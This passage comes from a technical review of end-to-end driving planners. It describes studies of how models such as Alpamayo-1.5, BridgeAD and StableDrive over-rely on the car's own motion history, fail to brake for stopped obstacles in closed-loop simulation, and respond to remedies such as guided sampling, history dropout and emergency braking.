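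Only Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test. With the correct speed as input, AdaptiveAD completed 19.2% of its routes successfully and VAD 16.9%, a difference of about five routes out of 220. Both planners lost only three or four points when they were given half the true speed. A planner that just continued at the speed it was given would have slowed down at every step and soon almost stopped, so both were probably using other cues as well.

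The shortcut could also return through the first branch's training. Without the car's motion, moving objects blur in this branch's map, so training makes the map resemble the sharper one in the second branch. According to the paper, this matching could leak information about the car's motion into the first branch, but the leak should be small because the matching concentrates on other road users.

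*Bridging Past and Future* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents BridgeAD, a planner that leaves out the car's measured motion but keeps a memory of its own recent predictions and plans. In closed-loop tests on NeuroNCAP, a simulator that turns nuScenes recordings into dangerous situations, BridgeAD still collided in most runs (76.2%), but less often than UniAD (88.6%), VAD (92.5%) and SparseDrive (93.9%), a planner with a similar design. A larger version of BridgeAD collided in 72.6% of runs.

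It is also unclear how much of that gain comes from reusing past plans. Removing the part that does this raised the open-loop error from 0.59 to 0.71 metres, but the published ablations don't repeat the comparison in the simulator. BridgeAD also detects and tracks other vehicles better than SparseDrive, which could prevent collisions by itself.

A plan made half a second ago can be out of date by the time the planner reuses it. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Not All History Helps*, designed StableDrive for moments when a car brakes, stops or restarts. StableDrive stores only its previous plan, and a learned filter controls how much that plan influences the next one. Storing more plans raised the average collision rate from 0.66% with one plan to 0.83% with two and 0.87% with four.

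Liu and colleagues also collected 189 nuScenes frames from scenes with stops, restarts and other changes of speed. StableDrive's average collision rate on them was 1.49%, about half the 3.08% of an earlier planner with a less selective memory, but the difference is equivalent to only three frames. The nuScenes results are open-loop and the NAVSIM results come from short scenes, so neither comes from a full closed-loop drive. In an open-loop test, which replays a recording, an outdated plan can't keep the car at a green light, because the human driver pulls away regardless and the next frame shows the car moving.

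### Alpamayo-1.5 and the stopped car

The most thorough study of a current driving model is Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. It examines NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, which receives images from four cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. The model writes a short explanation of what it should do, then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Cercola and colleagues asked why it sometimes drives into a stationary obstacle in its own lane. They distinguish three possible faults:

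- the model's visual features contain no information about the obstacle;
- the part that generates the path can't produce a safe stop;
- the information is present and a stop is possible, but the obstacle has too little influence on the path.

The test used pairs of CARLA scenes with matching images, car motion and recorded history, except that one scene in each pair contained an obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the generated paths entered the space it occupied. At six new sites with different layouts and appearance, the figure was 65.0%.

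The visual features contained enough information for a simple linear classifier to tell scenes with an obstacle from empty ones with an AUC of 0.998, meaning it would rank a random obstacle scene above a random empty one 99.8% of the time. Yet the model's plans entered the obstacle's space in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away. At 8 metres, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late.

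Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time on 120 recorded clips of real driving to find out what controlled the plan instead. Removing the record of the car's own motion shifted the plan along the road about ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. On 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic, the ratio was about twelve. Relative to the motion record, the cameras had much more influence on sideways movement than on movement along the road. Swapping the model's written explanation for another changed the plan least.

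A separate test rotated a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Most plans already included hard braking with the vehicle this close, so there may have been little room for a stronger response.

### What happened when the model drove

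The model might correct a faulty plan as it drives, so the team tested Alpamayo-1.5 in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real recorded scenes. They placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead and let the model replan repeatedly as it approached. Front collisions rose from about a quarter of the 24 scenes to about four-fifths. Stopping would have required only gentle braking, at 0.35 to 1.4 metres per second squared.

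The inserted vehicle might have looked unnatural, so a stricter test used a car already in the recording. The car either drove on as recorded or stopped at a point on its recorded path. In 24 scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 had to brake to avoid it.

| Condition in the 24 scenes | Runs with contact | Median smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead drives on | 0 | 24.31 |
| Car ahead stops | 13 | −0.02 |
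| Car ahead stops, with run-time guidance | 0 | 18.08 |

A negative gap means that the two vehicles overlapped. The model did slow down for the stopped car, by about 2 metres per second compared with the run in which the car drove on, but this often wasn't enough.

### Guiding the plan without retraining

The last row of the table uses a method that Cercola and colleagues designed to test whether the model could produce a safe stop at all. Alpamayo-1.5 generates a path by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps. The guidance adds a correction to each step:

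xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt·v(xₖ) − ηₖ·∇E(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the unfinished path, v is the trained network's usual adjustment, and Δt is the step size. E is a penalty that grows as the path runs past a safe stopping point in front of the obstacle. Its gradient ∇E points in the direction that raises the penalty fastest, so subtracting it pulls the path back. ηₖ sets the strength of this correction, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and adds 3.8 milliseconds of computation.

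When the team gave the model the obstacle's exact position and size, the share of paths entering the obstacle's space fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. The model can therefore generate a stop, which rules out the second fault. All the remaining cases at the original sites were 8 metres from the obstacle, where some vehicles had too little room to stop. So about a quarter of the paths counted in the original 58.1% may have been physically unavoidable, and these are weak evidence of how the model uses its cameras.

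A real car can't measure every obstacle perfectly, so Cercola and colleagues trained a small network to estimate an obstacle's presence and distance from the model's visual features. With these estimates, 11.7% of the paths at the new sites entered the obstacle's space, and the guidance caused no measurable loss of progress on empty roads. But the estimates failed when the team moved from CARLA's images to AlpaSim's. Retraining the network helped, but it still had trouble telling a stopped car ahead from a moving one. The closed-loop results depend on exact positions and on guidance that was always on.

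Like the safety filter that Lee added to the copying drone, this guidance makes the plan safer without changing what the network has learned.

### Whether this amounts to copying

The tenfold difference between removing the motion record and blanking the cameras doesn't prove that the planner uses a shortcut. A perfect planner could produce the same difference, because a car's speed helps determine where it will be in a few seconds. At a constant 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. If a planner without its motion record misjudges that speed by 2 metres per second, its planned final position shifts by almost 13 metres. On a clear road, blanking the cameras should affect the planned speed much less.

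A missing motion record and a black image are also unusual inputs, so part of each shift may be a reaction to strange data, which makes the exact ratio hard to interpret. Relying heavily on the car's own motion is not necessarily harmful, as Canevaro and colleagues showed with their reward-trained planner.

Another of the study's findings has a similar weakness. In 273 recorded scenes, the distance Alpamayo-1.5 planned to travel was correlated with its speed (0.645) but not with the distance to a stationary object ahead (0.009). Most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb that the driver didn't need to brake for, so their distance would have had little effect on a good planner's output either.

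The matched scenes are much better evidence, because the car's speed and history are the same with and without the obstacle. A safe planner should change its plan a lot when an obstacle appears in its lane, and Alpamayo-1.5 changed its plan too little. In the closed-loop tests, this caused collisions even when there was time to stop.

Even so, a weak response to an obstacle may not come from copying. People rarely drive at speed towards a stationary obstacle in their lane, so recordings contain few examples of the braking required. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes. A model might simply have learned too little about this situation, or the shortage might have allowed a rule of copying past motion to survive training. The classifier can't distinguish between these explanations because, like any probe, it can't show that the model uses the information it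 detects. The hazards were also all synthetic.

Two other models failed in related ways. Senna, which outputs its driving decisions as text, output a decision to slow or stop in 12% of cases with a stopped vehicle ahead and 12% without one, although it often described the vehicle. Changing its speed input did change how often it braked. VaVAM plans from video and receives no speed reading, yet it collided on the same AlpaSim scenes as Alpamayo-1.5 and at the same rate. Replacing its video with a single repeated frame made its planned paths too short to reach the obstacle. It therefore seems to infer its own motion from the video, much like the CARLA history policies whose past frames Chuang and colleagues replaced with copies.

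### Remedies in large driving models

History dropout has been tested once in a large driving model. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) trained a planner around a four-billion-parameter vision-language model for a competition in AlpaSim. The planner received two camera frames and five measurements of the car's motion from the last 0.4 seconds. Front collisions were common, and in 64% of them the planner's last path before impact included no braking. Hiratsuka and colleagues suspected that the planner was relying on the motion measurements.

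One experiment continued training an earlier version of the model with the motion history hidden in half of the examples, but always kept the current speed. The resulting planner scored 0.495 out of 1 on 150 closed-loop scenes, compared with 0.517 for the main model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.082 to +0.037, so the test shows neither a benefit nor clear harm. It also isn't a clean test of dropout, because the extra training lasted only three passes through the data and included several other changes, and the model could still use the current speed as a shortcut.

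Averaging each new plan with up to three earlier ones brought no clear gain either. A separate emergency brake, which used an object detector and fixed rules, raised the score from 0.517 to 0.599. Scenes with at-fault collisions fell from an average of 34 to 11, but other vehicles hit the car from behind more often. The team tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so its benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

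No published work appears to have tested an adversarial bottleneck, or keyframe weighting by action prediction error, on a real car or in a large driving model. Sudhakar and colleagues tested their related weights only in open loop. ChauffeurNet's road tests did not include a version trained without dropout for comparison, and in its road tests Horizon Robotics removed an input altogether instead of hiding it at random.
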